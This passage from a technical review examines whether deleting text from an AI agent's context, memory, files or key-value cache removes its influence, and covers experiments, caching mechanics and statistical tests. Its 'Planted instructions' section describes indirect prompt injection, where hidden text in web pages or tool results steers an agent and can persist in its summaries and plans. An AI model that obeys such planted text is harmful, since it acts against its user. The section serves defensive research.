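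Without deletion, the agents fixed averages of 72.6 and 74.6 bugs. Deletion after two turns significantly reduced the number of fixes in five of 42 results, and immediate deletion did so in 19 of 42.

An agent that never reads its tool outputs is close to a never-exposed control for those outputs. It fixed 14 bugs or none, compared with 69 or 70 for an agent that had each output for two turns before losing it. Nearly all of those outputs were gone from the context by the time the agent finished, but they had plainly affected the result. (The 14 fixes without any output may come from the bug descriptions or from fixes the model had memorized in training.)

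The agents still fixed 59 and 43 bugs when everything was deleted after two turns. The context then held little more than the task and the latest two turns. Earlier work could affect later steps only through those two turns, as a fact survived in Ohrimenko's five-message window, or through the code the agent had already changed. The researchers didn't separate these routes. The comparison also doesn't isolate the deleted text's influence, because an agent in the delayed condition could reopen a file and keep its contents in context for another two turns.

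Deleting all the reasoning did not detectably reduce the number of fixes at either timing. The reasoning could still have had an influence, because the agent had already turned it into commands and edits before the software deleted it. These deletions were also smaller than deletions of tool outputs, because reasoning takes up far fewer tokens.

The way the software deleted text also affected the agent's behaviour. Trae agent fixed 73 bugs when the software immediately deleted half of its tool outputs whole, but only 29 when it deleted a random half of the tokens in every output. The agent also got stuck repeating the same command in 67 runs with token deletion, compared with 8 when whole outputs were deleted. Based on the logs, the researchers think the agent sometimes mistook the fragments for corrupted files and tried to repair them. A never-exposed control would have no damaged text to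 repair, so a clean placeholder is probably safer than cutting words out of a document.

The timing of removal matters most, which fits Yao and colleagues' finding that removing the source stopped all leaks if the agent had not yet written anything based on it. Software that screens tool results for private data should therefore do so before the model reads them. Screening the history every few turns would shorten the context but come too late to prevent most of the influence.

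### Agents that read deleted text again

Agents also recovered deleted text by rereading files. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues counted a file read as a repeat if at least 80% of its distinct lines had appeared in an earlier read. Without deletion, 19% of Mini-SWE-agent's reads and 9% of Trae agent's were repeats. When the software deleted everything after two turns, these rates rose to 2.4 and 7.5 times those levels, respectively.

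Agents repeated file reads specifically to replace deleted outputs, not because a patchy history made them more repetitive in general. The software chose at random which outputs to delete, so the researchers could compare deleted and surviving outputs within the same run. With a quarter of the tool outputs deleted after two turns, Trae agent repeated 28% of the file reads whose output had been deleted, but only 9% of those whose output survived. For Mini-SWE-agent, the figures were 22% and 11%. The agents repeated reads with surviving outputs about as often as they did when nothing was deleted.

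This often cancels the savings developers hope to get from deleting text. Runs were significantly longer in half of the 42 results with delayed deletion. Changing old text also stops the server from reusing its cached results for everything after the change. When the researchers estimated costs with the usual discount for cached text, none of these 42 results was cheaper than leaving the history alone, and 26 were significantly more expensive. However, they tested only one model, ran each configuration only once per bug, and deleted text at random. A sensible product would choose what to delete more carefully, which might lead to less rereading.

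Some developers rely on agents being able to recover text this way. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes software in which the agent labels each stretch of its work as exploration or action. When the context gets too long, the software deletes the records of actions first, because an edit stays in the file even after its record is gone. It deletes the record of an exploration only after deleting the records of all the actions that depended on it.

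Semenov and Dorofeev's agent worked through 89 tasks in a single session, with its context limited to 80,000 tokens, and scored 68.3%. The same model with a fresh session for every task scored 68.4%. With a limit of about 50,000 tokens, the software started deleting code explorations that the agent still needed, so the agent examined the same code again. It was about as accurate as before but took up to twice as long per task. Semenov and Dorofeev measured accuracy and cost, so the nearly equal scores don't show that earlier tasks had no influence on later ones.

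This kind of recovery is a problem for a user who wants something forgotten. If software removes the user's address from the context and the agent later needs a starting point for a walk, the agent may well find the address in its notes. The software that Semenov and Dorofeev describe also never deletes anything the user wrote, so in the clinic session the user's message with the address would remain even after everything the agent did with it had been removed.

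### Files, messages and outside services

Suppose the agent in the clinic session also books the appointment, adds it to the user's calendar and writes a small script that checks the walking route every Thursday. The user then deletes the message containing the address.

| What the agent left behind | What it contains | What can happen later |
|---|---|---|
| Saved note | The address | Software adds it to the context of a new session |
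| Calendar entry | "Leave at 9:40 for Harbour Street" | The agent reads it when it checks the calendar |
| Script | The address, as the starting point | The computer runs it every Thursday |
| Booking form sent to the clinic | The address | The clinic's confirmation email quotes it |
| Search request | The address | The map company keeps it in its logs |

The calendar entry doesn't contain the address, so searching the user's account for the address would miss the entry. The confirmation email brings the address back into the agent's context from outside, even if someone has cleaned up everything on the user's side. Clearing the agent's context wouldn't stop the script, because it runs without a model and already contains everything it needs.

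The user or the developer can delete the note, the calendar entry and the script if they know about them. Only the clinic and the map company can delete the rest. Xu and colleagues point out that an outside party's confirmation of a deletion doesn't verify it, and that correcting a record doesn't undo a disclosure. Yao and colleagues' guarantee also excludes actions the agent has already taken.

Researchers have tested these routes much less than conversations and memory stores. Xu and colleagues reviewed work up to 25 August 2026, and none of the agent studies they describe tested plans, tool outputs, shared memory and independent agents together. *ToolDelete*, the study closest to the question of actions, retrained a model to remove its ability to use certain tools. In one test, the model's score on tasks that needed those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while its score with other tools stayed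 at about 73. The researchers did not check whether the model's earlier tool calls had left information in files, messages or outside services, which retraining would not remove.

The October study of programming agents fills part of this gap, because it tracked deleted outputs that returned to the context from the files. But those files existed before the agent started work, so the study didn't test the case in the table above, where the agent itself copied the information somewhere new.

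### Planted instructions

Web pages, emails and documents sometimes contain text written to make an agent do something its user never asked for. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The user may never see the text, because the agent reads it in a tool result and continues working. If a detector flags the page a few steps later, the obvious response is to remove it from the context.

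Yao and colleagues point out that existing defences try to prevent planted text from causing harm or to detect it, but don't deal with its effects after detection. By the time a detector reacts, the agent may have written a summary or a plan based on the text. Their ToolSandbox episodes are a version of this case, since the target arrives in a tool result that the user never sees. Removing that result rarely stopped the leaks.

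They also tested information-flow control, a defence that tracks where data came from and blocks its use in sensitive operations. It stopped the agent from passing the target in tool inputs that take identifiers, such as an account or a recipient. The agent still revealed the target in ordinary text in 92 to 100% of episodes, because the defence restricts what the agent can do with the information but does not remove it.

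These tests show that content from a flagged source can resurface, but not how often an agent keeps obeying a planted instruction, since they targeted facts and identifiers rather than commands. The provider experiment comes closest to measuring this, because the revoked preference was an instruction, though a legitimate one. The agent usually kept following it after the researchers removed its source. Summaries are also a concern, because Min and Chen's agents carried out even mistaken to-do entries. If a planted instruction became such an entry, the agent would probably treat it as part of its own plan.

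An attacker's instruction might persist less often than a user's preference, because developers train models to distrust commands in tool results. But it might persist more often if a summary restates the command without showing that it came from a web page. Until someone measures this, it is safer to treat everything the agent wrote after reading the page as suspect. Tool calls that the agent has planned but not yet made are the most urgent to check, because cleaning the context afterwards can't reverse a payment or unsend a message.

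## Traces in the model's cached computation

The key-value cache can also carry removed information, but only as numbers that the model computed for each token. Summaries, notes and files carry it as text that a person could find and read.

### How later tokens absorb earlier ones

A model represents each token as a list of numbers and updates that list in a series of layers. In each layer, it computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from the current representation of token i. It compares the query with the keys of token i and every earlier token, then uses the results as weights in an average of those tokens' values:

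wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ≤ᵢ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

oᵢ = Σⱼ≤ᵢ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of a key. Researchers call this operation attention. The model adds the result, oᵢ, to the token's representation, processes that representation further and passes it to the next layer, which computes a new query, key and value from it. The cache stores the keys and values from every layer.

In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. From the second layer on, they also depend on earlier tokens, because the first layer has mixed those tokens' values into the representation.

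Suppose a context holds a token from the user's address (token 1) and a token from a later message (token 2). Software then deletes token 1, and the model processes a new token 3. The table below uses single numbers and leaves out all processing except attention.

| | With token 1 in the context | Without token 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 value of token 1 | 10 | – |
| Layer 1 value of token 2 | 2 | 2 |
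| Weights in token 2's average | 0.25 on token 1, 0.75 on itself | 1 on itself |
| Result for token 2 | 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 | 2 |
| Token 2 on entering layer 2, if it started at 1 | 5 | 3 |

Deleting token 1's entries removes its influence in layer 1, where the only value left for token 3 to use is token 2's value of 2, as if the address had never arrived. But the model computed token 2's layer 2 key and value from a 5, and the deletion doesn't change them. The model has to process token 2 again to compute them from a 3, as it would have done without token 1.

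The deletion also gives the altered entry more weight. *PeekKV* (2026), a paper on shrinking caches, shows that if the deleted token had attention weight w and the query stays the same, every other weight is divided by 1 − w. If token 3 would have put a weight of 0.5 on token 1 and 0.3 on token 2, then with token 1 deleted it puts 0.6 on token 2.

Deletion also moves the later text to earlier positions, so its stored keys encode the wrong positions. Software can adjust the keys, but as Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, this does not redo the computation that involved the deleted text.

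### Ordinary caching avoids the problem

Commercial servers normally recompute everything after the first change to a context. If a developer deletes the message about 14 Alder Row from the start of a session, the server reuses none of the values it cached for the later text, so any remaining influence must come through the text itself.

Full recomputation is slow even when the deletion is one sentence, because the time it takes depends on how much text follows the deletion. In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the time to fully recompute and produce an answer rose 17.6-fold as contexts grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. That gives people who run their own models a reason to edit the cache in place.

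Other software saves memory by evicting the cache entries that seem least useful. Some of these methods deliberately keep part of what they evict. *ResKV* (Zhan, Chen and Shang, 2026) groups the evicted tokens and stores an average key, an average value and a count for each group. Each group therefore still contributes to attention, which limits forgetting, as a good compaction summary does.

### Cutting a target out of the cache

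Yao and colleagues tested the in-place edit on running agents, using 30 episodes from each of their three collections. The last column gives the average distance between the agent's tool calls and the control's.

| What the researchers did | LongMemEval leaks | ToolSandbox leaks | AgentDojo leaks | Distance from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 97% | 0.38 |
| Cut only the target's entries | 63% | 93% | 13% | 0.47 |
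| Cut the target's entries and those of all derived items | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.23 |
| Restored the state before the target and reran the rest | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |

Cutting out only the target left most of the leaks in two collections, and it disturbed the agent's actions more than doing nothing did. Yao and colleagues attribute the leaks to the mechanism above, since the model had computed the surrounding entries while attending to the target. They attribute the disturbance to cache damage, because removing entries from the middle leaves a state that the model misreads.

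The mechanism is real, but this experiment doesn't show that it caused the leaks. The agent could have copied the target from its own answers, summaries and plans, which were still in the context after the cut.

The source-removal test described earlier can roughly separate the two explanations. It also deleted the source text and kept the derived items, but the model apparently processed the remaining text again, since it recomputed 200 tokens on average, compared with 36 when nothing was forgotten. Those agents leaked at least as often in all three collections, so the visible text can account for all the leaks. The comparison is loose because the samples differ in size and a damaged cache may make a model worse at repeating anything.

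The third row of the table supports the same conclusion. Any later text that remained after that deletion kept cached values that the model had computed while the target was in its context, yet no agent stated the target in 90 episodes. But Yao and colleagues searched only for the target's text. The remaining distance of 0.23 could come from the old cached values or from the missing derived items, of which the control would have had its own versions.

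### Evidence from cached values alone

An experiment that isolates the cache's effect has to keep the visible text the same and change only the cached values. Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *MEMENTO*. They trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. Their software then deletes the block's entries from the cache but keeps the summary's entries, which the model computed while the block was still in the cache.

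In one test, the researchers let an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write each summary as usual, then discarded the cache and recomputed it from only the question and the unchanged summaries. Accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%, so the original cache entries had contained useful information that the summaries' text did not. Some of the drop may have occurred because the researchers had trained the model with the original entries available, so recomputing them put it in a situation it had not been trained for.

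A second test showed that specific facts can survive this way. The researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block of an existing reasoning trace whose summaries were unrelated to it. They then trained a small separate network to guess the digits from a summary's cached entries.

| Cached entries the network used | Digits correct, Qwen3-8B | Digits correct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
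| Summary of the block with the passcode | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| The next summary, computed after the block's deletion | 26.7% | 23.0% |
| The summary before the passcode appeared | About 10% | About 10% |

Random guessing gets 10% of digits right. The middle row matters most for forgetting. The model computed the next summary's entries after the software had deleted the block, so the passcode must have reached them through the first summary's entries. Cached influence can therefore spread to text the model processes after the deletion.

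The result also fits the layer-by-layer account. In the smaller model, the next summary's entries gave 10.8% accuracy in the fourth layer and 26.5% in the last.

These percentages are for single digits. If errors on the five digits were independent, 65.2% accuracy per digit would give the whole passcode about 12% of the time, and 26.7% about once in 700 attempts. The guesses came from a network trained for the purpose, with direct access to the cache, so the test shows that the information was there but doesn't show that the model would ever have written it.

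Li and colleagues tested whether deleted text still affects what a model writes. They put two sentences into a long stretch of irrelevant text, each giving a different "magic number" for the same random key. After the model had processed everything, they deleted the first sentence and asked for the key's number. The remaining text didn't state the deleted number, so the model could only get it from the cache. With full recomputation, an 8-billion-parameter model answered almost perfectly. It did badly when they instead deleted the sentence's cache entries and corrected the positions of the rest. When this or another approximate method failed, the answer often contained extra numbers. Recomputing 15% of the later text, whether just after the deletion or just before the question, was also unreliable.

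In some cases, nearly all of the influence is in the later entries. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) studied decisions that depend on one field in a context. Across four model families, the field's own key and value accounted for less than 1% of the decision, because the model had already stored its conclusion in the entries of later tokens. When a model answered directly, changing the field's own entries did not affect its decision. An 8-billion-parameter model that first wrote out its reasoning corrected its decision every time, presumably because it used the field again as it reasoned.

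So cached values can carry removed information by themselves. It is still unclear how often this makes an agent leak information or act differently, because the agent experiment did not separate the effects of cached values from those of visible text, and the experiments that did separate them did not use running agents.

### Cheaper repairs

Several groups have looked for a faster repair than recomputing everything. Li and colleagues' KVEraser uses a trained add-on to the model to replace the deleted span's entries with new ones that counteract its effect, and leaves the later entries as they are. It nearly matched full recomputation on the magic-number test, and its time rose by only 29.6% between the shortest and longest contexts. The researchers also used it to remove planted instructions that had made a model choose the wrong tool. It did better on this task than the other fast methods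 but worse than full recomputation, which took 10.7 times as long.

Yu and colleagues recompute a small share of the later text, choosing the passages most relevant to the next question. On the magic-number test, recomputing 2% of that text gave 89.6% to 100% correct answers across five models. For two of the models, recomputing the same share as scattered individual tokens instead of whole passages lowered the score by more than 80 percentage points.

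These methods restore correct answers, which is a weaker goal than removing all of the deleted text's influence. KVEraser computes its replacement entries from the text that the user wants removed, and the later entries still reflect that text. Yu and colleagues' method leaves 98% of the later entries unrepaired, and a different question would need different repairs. The passcode test suggests that someone with access to such a cache might still recover the deleted text. Either method may be good enough for a developer who wants an agent to stop using an outdated tool result, but full recomputation is safer for deleting a home address.

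*Memory as a cache* (2026) instead changes the model's design so that deleting a block of text leaves exactly the stored memory that would exist if the model had never encoded it. In small models trained to copy rare words from earlier text, deleting the blocks containing the evidence lowered accuracy from about 60% to 36%, the level they reached without any memory of other blocks. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and very long contexts, deleting and then generating took about an eighth of a second, compared with 14 to 30 seconds for recomputing a standard model's cache. The method doesn't help with existing models, and it wouldn't remove a summary that states the deleted fact.

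### Whether influence fades by itself

These repairs matter because the influence of old text can persist through several summaries. In the passcode test, it weakened from one summary to the next. In a small model that Kontonis and colleagues built to study the effect, it declined gradually but was still detectable seven summaries later.

In *Plans Don't Persist* (June 2026, since revised), Mehta and Datta measured something similar in agents. Their main agent used Llama 3.1 70B to do household tasks in a text simulation, such as heating an object and putting it away. Early in each task, they asked the agent for a complete plan, which then stayed in its context.

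They compared two histories of each task, a method they call replay pairing. History A was the real one. History B contained the same actions and observations, but without the request for a plan and the agent's answer. At every step they gave the model both histories and recorded its hidden state, which is its internal representation of the last token. They discarded whatever the model wrote in response to B and continued with the actions from A. The contrast between the two hidden states is

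1 − cos(h_A, h_B)

which is zero when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Before the plan appeared, the contrast was practically zero, as it should be.

The contrast fell from 0.453 one step after the plan to 0.110 after one more action and observation, and to 0.027 by the fifth step. The same model's contrast fell faster on question-answering tasks, from 0.445 to 0.036 in one step. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern. But the contrast doesn't fade in every model. In Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before acting, it grew from 0.030 at the second step to about 0.13 by the nineteenth.

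The first version of the paper concluded that standard agents don't carry a plan forward in their internal state and have to reread it from the context. The revised version, retitled *Plans Fade Fast*, warns that a small contrast does not show forgetting, so the earlier conclusion no longer stands.

### Why a fading contrast does not mean fading influence

Both histories contain the actions the agent took because of the plan and the thoughts it wrote while following it. Suppose the plan was to fetch an apple, heat it and put it in the fridge. Two steps later, both histories include the agent picking up the apple and walking to the microwave. The next step is fairly obvious with or without the plan, so the hidden states are similar. The contrast would be small even if the plan had determined every action.

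Replay pairing mainly captures the plan's direct influence rather than its mediated influence. It measures how much difference the plan's own text still makes when everything derived from it stays in place. A control that had never been exposed to the plan would have had to choose its own actions from the start.

Mehta and Datta's results for a reasoning model show how derived text hides the plan's effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B often restates parts of the plan in its written reasoning, and the replay copied that reasoning into both histories. On five tasks, the model's contrast one step after the plan was only 0.022, which made the plan look unimportant to it. The contrast rose to 0.058 when the researchers also removed the earlier reasoning from history B. The same removal changed Llama's contrast by less than 5%, since Llama writes no such reasoning blocks.

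Llama's behaviour also doesn't suggest that the plan stopped mattering. Another language model judged whether each action fitted the plan, and it found no clear departure in 49 of the 80 household tasks. This is weak evidence of influence, because the agent might have acted the same way without writing a plan. But the contrast had nearly disappeared by the fifth step, in tasks where the agent could take up to 20 steps.

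The contrast has other weaknesses as a measure. History B is shorter than history A, so later text sits at different positions, which may account for some of the contrast. The contrast also depends heavily on the set-up. Llama's was 0.099 on the five tasks used for the reasoning model, but it averaged at least 0.445 on every type of task in the main experiment.

### What happened when the plan was deleted

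Mehta and Datta also tested how deletion affects success. The Llama agent attempted 30 household tasks five times under each of four conditions, with a limit of 20 steps.

| What the context kept | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Everything | 56.7% |
| The system prompt and the last four messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the plan | 20.7% |
| The same, plus the plan whenever a detector judged that its effect had faded | 24.7% |

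Deleting old messages seriously hurt the agent's performance, and keeping the plan did not help. The small differences among the last three rows are well within chance. The agent therefore failed mostly because it had lost something other than the plan, which Mehta and Datta think was the record of its actions and observations. For example, an agent can't do much with a plan to search the cupboards if it doesn't know which ones it has already searched.

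The accounting agent that Lodha and colleagues tested didn't need its old tool calls because every new result showed the whole form. In the household simulation, though, four messages probably don't show where everything is.

The test therefore provides little evidence about how long a plan influences an agent. No condition deleted the plan while keeping the rest of the history. Such a condition would have measured how much the agent still relied on the plan's text, although the history would still have contained earlier actions that the plan had influenced.

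## How to test whether influence remains

A developer can look for remaining influence in an agent's text, its answers, its actions or its internal state. Influence can persist in one of these without showing up in the others, so finding none in one place doesn't rule it out elsewhere.

| Method | What a positive result shows | What a negative result can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the remaining text | A copy of the information survives | Paraphrases, clues and changed choices |
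| Asking the agent whether it used the text | Little, because agents also credit text that made no difference | Most influence, because agents rarely report it |
| Asking for the information in several ways | The agent can still give it out | Questions nobody tried, and influence the agent never states |
| Asking the same question many times | The agent gives it out at least occasionally | Anything a different question would reveal |
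| Offering a choice the information would affect | The information still affects that choice, if the control chooses differently | Effects on other choices |
| Comparing how often the agent and the control take each action | Something still differs, possibly damage from the removal | Small differences and rare actions |
| Comparing hidden states with the control's | The model's internal processing differs | Differences at other layers or later steps |

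### What to watch for in each method

A text search takes little effort and is worth doing first. If it finds the address somewhere it doesn't appear in the control, the developer can stop testing and fix the removal.

Asking the agent whether it used the text is unreliable, because it may miss real influence or report influence that didn't occur. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini credited a user's suggestion in 71% of the cases where the suggestion had changed its answer, but also in 65% of the cases where it hadn't. Claude Opus 5.5 credited only 10% of the suggestions that had changed its answer. Special training made four smaller models much more accurate, but the best-studied of them was still wrong in about one in six cases. All of these models had the text in their context, whereas an agent whose text has been removed can't reread it before answering.

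Questions that ask for the information are more useful if the control can't answer them. Yao and colleagues also put every question to the control and dropped any that seemed to produce a leak there. Failures to answer also need checking, because the agent may have answered in a format the scoring program didn't read, as Saleh and colleagues found, or its memory search may have missed evidence still in the store, as Zhang and colleagues showed.

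A choice between two similar options can reveal influence the agent never states, as the revoked preference did. To cover more than one decision, a developer can run both agents many times and record how often each takes each action. A common measure of the difference is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ |P(a) − Q(a)|

P(a) and Q(a) are the shares of runs in which the two agents take action a. The distance is 0 if the two shares match for every action and 1 if the agents have no actions in common. With only two possible actions, it equals the difference in how often the agents choose one of them.

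This doesn't work for free text, where nearly every reply is different. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes tests that compare whole samples of replies, designed to check whether a company is serving the model it advertises. These tests can miss real differences. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), one such test detected the substitution of a lower-precision version of a smaller model less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5% of the time, no better than its false alarm rate. The same model could also look different when different software served it, so a developer should run the agent and the control on the same system.

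Differences in hidden states between a history with a plan and one without it are hard to interpret, because the histories can differ in other ways too. They may differ in length, for example, so Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, suggest replacing the missing plan with irrelevant text of the same length. In one run, they removed written reasoning from only one history, and this alone made the hidden states differ by 0.02 before the plan appeared.

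A further experiment can show whether such a difference affects the model's predictions. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), researchers deleted a model's earlier reasoning, then copied in a hidden state from a run that still had it. If the model's predictions move back towards those of the run with the reasoning intact, that hidden state carries some of the deleted reasoning's influence.

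### Omitting one piece of information and asking again

Zhou and colleagues test influence by leaving out one piece of information and generating the answer again. Each piece supports a known answer. The model answers once with everything present and four times without the piece. The label depends on how many of those four answers match the answer the piece supports.

| Answer with the piece present | Matching answers without it | Label |
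|---|---|---|
| Matches | 0 or 1 of 4 | Influential |
| Matches | 2 of 4 | Unscored |
| Matches | 3 or 4 of 4 | Non-influential |
| Does not match | Any number | Non-influential |

In one case, a user suggested that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in the television series *Dallas*, and the model agreed. Without the suggestion, it answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times, so the suggestion influenced its answer. In another case, the user suggested that Monopoly has 32 houses, and the model gave that answer every time even without the suggestion.

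A test of eleven leading models used 1,708 questions, each with one correct and one wrong suggestion. Wrong suggestions influenced the models in 0.6 to 5.9% of cases on trivia questions and 3.1 to 11.8% on questions about common misconceptions. They influenced Qwen3-8B, a small model, much more often, in 24% of cases across both kinds of question.

They checked the labels on a smaller set of 97 questions by generating eight answers with the suggestion and eight without. The share of answers that matched rose by at least 82 percentage points on average for suggestions they had labelled influential, and by 7 to 9 points for the others. They used a language model to judge matches because an answer can mention a word without giving it as the answer, as in "Vivaldi wrote it, not Bach". That model sometimes treated "rain" and "raindrops" as different answers, which made a suggestion look influential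 when it wasn't.

The method works better for questions with one short answer than for close choices by an agent. In the control condition of the provider experiment, the agent avoided the first provider 32% of the time. If a text has no effect on that rate, the agent will still avoid the provider in 32% of runs, and in 62% of those, at most one of four runs without the text will match. The rule would therefore wrongly label the text as influential about 20% of the time. Comparing rates over many runs works better for such choices.

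Leaving out one piece at a time can also hide influence. If two messages state the address, omitting one may change nothing, so a developer should omit both.

### Omitting one document and replaying the search

An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, so testing one answer isn't enough. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) tested how single documents affect a whole search. Their agent, running on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, answered questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It could search up to four times and received up to ten passages each time.

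For each passage the agent had read, the researchers returned to the search that found it, removed that passage from the results and let the agent continue from there. Everything before that point stayed the same. They then compared the two runs in three ways:

- how much worse the final answer was without the passage
- how much worse the agent's next search was at finding the passages it needed
- how many more turns the agent took

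They rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and added the three together. A passage that changed nothing scored 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4. The last figure is 0.4 because the change in turns ranged from −2 to +3, so zero falls two fifths of the way along that range. A score above 1.4 means the passage helped the agent overall.

One question was which political party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. An early passage named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent used her name in its next search, which found the answer. The early passage was essential even though it was not enough to answer the question on its own.

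The researchers scored 23,322 cases of an agent reading a passage, and 37% of the scores were above 1.4. They also gave each passage by itself to a model that hadn't done the search, and 97% of the passages that had helped the agent did not improve that model's answer. The correlation between a passage's usefulness to the agent and its usefulness to the other model was −0.026, which is practically zero. So a developer can't find the text that influenced an agent by looking for text that resembles the result.

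The 97% figure is less striking than it seems, because passages improved the separate model's answers in only 3.3% of all cases. As the researchers note, most of the helpful passages would therefore not have helped that model even if the two kinds of usefulness were unrelated. The correlation remained close to zero when they replaced the separate model with two standard search scores.

A larger problem with the test as a measure of influence is that the researchers didn't rerun searches with nothing removed to see how much the results varied anyway. They set the model to always choose its most likely token, but in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), programming agents with the same setting still diverged, typically after 32 tokens for one model and 56 for another, and sometimes used completely different strategies. Some of the passages that scored above 1.4 may therefore have made no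 real difference. Removing an obviously irrelevant passage in some runs would have been a useful comparison.

The score also measures how much a passage helped, but a passage can influence the agent by harming its work too. A passage that misled the agent would score below 1.4, and one that improved the answer but made the agent take more turns could score exactly 1.4. To test forgetting, a developer should look separately at each change, such as in answer quality or number of turns, whether it is for better or worse.

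### Total influence and influence left

Both tests omit text before the agent reads it, so the agent never produces anything from that text. They therefore measure total influence, including the part that passes through derived items. To find out how much influence is left when text is deleted after the agent has read it, a developer needs to compare the result with the never-exposed control. In the provider experiment, avoidance rates were 1.00 with nothing removed, 0.80 after removal and 0.32 in the control, so total influence was 0.68 and remaining influence was 0.48.

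Comparing only the agent's behavior before and after the removal is easier because it needs no control, but it can be misleading. If deleting a message doesn't change what the agent does, the message may have had no influence, or all of its influence may remain in the agent's notes.

The share of influence left puts the two figures together:

share left = d(agent after removal, control) / d(agent with nothing removed, control)

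Here d is any measure of how differently two agents behave. For the provider experiment, the share is 0.48 / 0.68, or about 71%. This estimate is imprecise because each agent made only 60 choices. If those choices were independent, a rough 95% interval would run from 50% to 85%.

Pathak and Krishna (2026) used this measure in *Who Taught the Robot That?* for simulated robots that learn from several people's corrections. When one person withdraws, the control is a robot that learned without that person from the start.

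Measuring the share of influence that remains requires testing all three agents. Saleh and colleagues never tested an agent that still had the deleted record, so their recovery rate of 68% isn't enough to calculate that share. If an agent with the record intact would have given the code in 85% of cases, the share would be 80%. If it would have given the code in 68% of cases, deletion removed none of the influence.

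A share above 100% is a sign that the removal damaged the agent. When Yao and colleagues cut only the target's entries from the cache, the distance between the agent's tool calls and the control's was 0.47, compared with 0.38 when they removed nothing. The share is therefore 124%, and at least some of the 0.47 must come from the damage. The share is also unstable when the total influence is small, because its denominator is then close to zero.

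### Ordinary variation between runs

Two runs of the same agent can differ even when nothing has changed, so a developer needs to know the size of that difference, called the noise floor. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by agents, measured it by repeating identical calls. Its main model gave a different score on about two thirds of the repeats. A second model, set to always choose the most likely token, still gave a different score on 2.7% of repeats.

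The floor matters most for distances, because a distance can't be negative. Suppose the control avoids a provider 32% of the time and a developer runs it five times, then another five. The avoidance rates in the two batches will differ by 23 percentage points on average, even though the agent is the same. The developer could mistake the total variation distance between such small samples for influence.

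Pathak and Krishna measured their floor by retraining the control robot with different random numbers. The robot with nothing removed was only 1.0 to 1.75 times as far from the control as these repeats were, so even a perfect removal method would have left a "share" of at least 57%, and about 100% in the worst case. They therefore subtracted the lowest share that the noise allows.

In a paired design, the developer gives both agents the same tasks and compares their results pair by pair, which reduces the effect of variation between tasks. For yes-or-no results, McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the two agents differ. If removal left no influence, each agent should have the "yes" in about half of those pairs. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) used this test to see whether more randomness in word choice made clinical agents less consistent. Of the 100 pairs that differed, 96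 showed less consistency with more randomness, a split far too uneven to be chance.

Their results also show why final success is too crude a measure. In 38 groups of five runs under identical conditions, the agent ordered different things for the same patient, yet all five runs in each group either passed or failed together, and usually they failed.

Repeated answers to one task shouldn't count as separate tasks. Saleh and colleagues handled this by resampling whole profiles 10,000 times, keeping each exposed agent with its control. This gave a 95% interval of 61.5% to 74.5% for their 68% recovery rate.

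### What zero leaks can show

If an agent leaks with probability p in each session, the chance of no leaks in 30 independent sessions is (1 − p)³⁰. The largest p that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

After zero leaks in 30 sessions, a developer can say with 95% confidence only that the true leak rate is below about 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of sessions gives a quick estimate of this limit, which is 10% here. An agent that leaks in one session out of twenty would have about a 21% chance of showing no leaks in 30 sessions.

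| Sessions with no leaks | Highest plausible leak rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Five answers from each of 30 sessions don't count as 150 sessions, because an agent that reveals nothing in one answer will probably reveal nothing in the others from that session. The limit applies only to the questions and kinds of session tested.

### Showing that two agents behave alike

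A small test can miss even a large difference, so failing to find one doesn't show that there isn't one. In a very large test, by contrast, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes about its own test of over 11,000 paired trials.

An equivalence test deals with both problems. The developer first chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would be acceptable, and then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the agent and the control. (A 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.) *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot control, allows three verdicts:

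- equivalent, if the whole interval is inside the margin
- different, if the whole interval is outside it
- inconclusive otherwise

The table applies this to the provider experiment with a margin of 10 percentage points either way. The intervals are approximate because they treat every choice as independent and ignore the pairing. The last row is hypothetical.

| Agent | Difference from the control | 90% interval | Verdict |
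|---|---|---|---|
| Source text removed | +48 points | +35 to +61 | Different |
| All matching text removed, including the provider's name | +3 points | −11 to +17 | Inconclusive |
| The same rates, with 600 choices per agent | +3 points | −1 to +8 | Equivalent |

Yao and colleagues found no significant difference for the agent in the second row, but the true difference could be as large as 17 points, or about a quarter of the total influence. They acknowledge this kind of limitation for their comparison of action distributions and leave equivalence testing to future work. In that comparison, they did show that their test could detect a difference, because it flagged sessions rebuilt after a text search.

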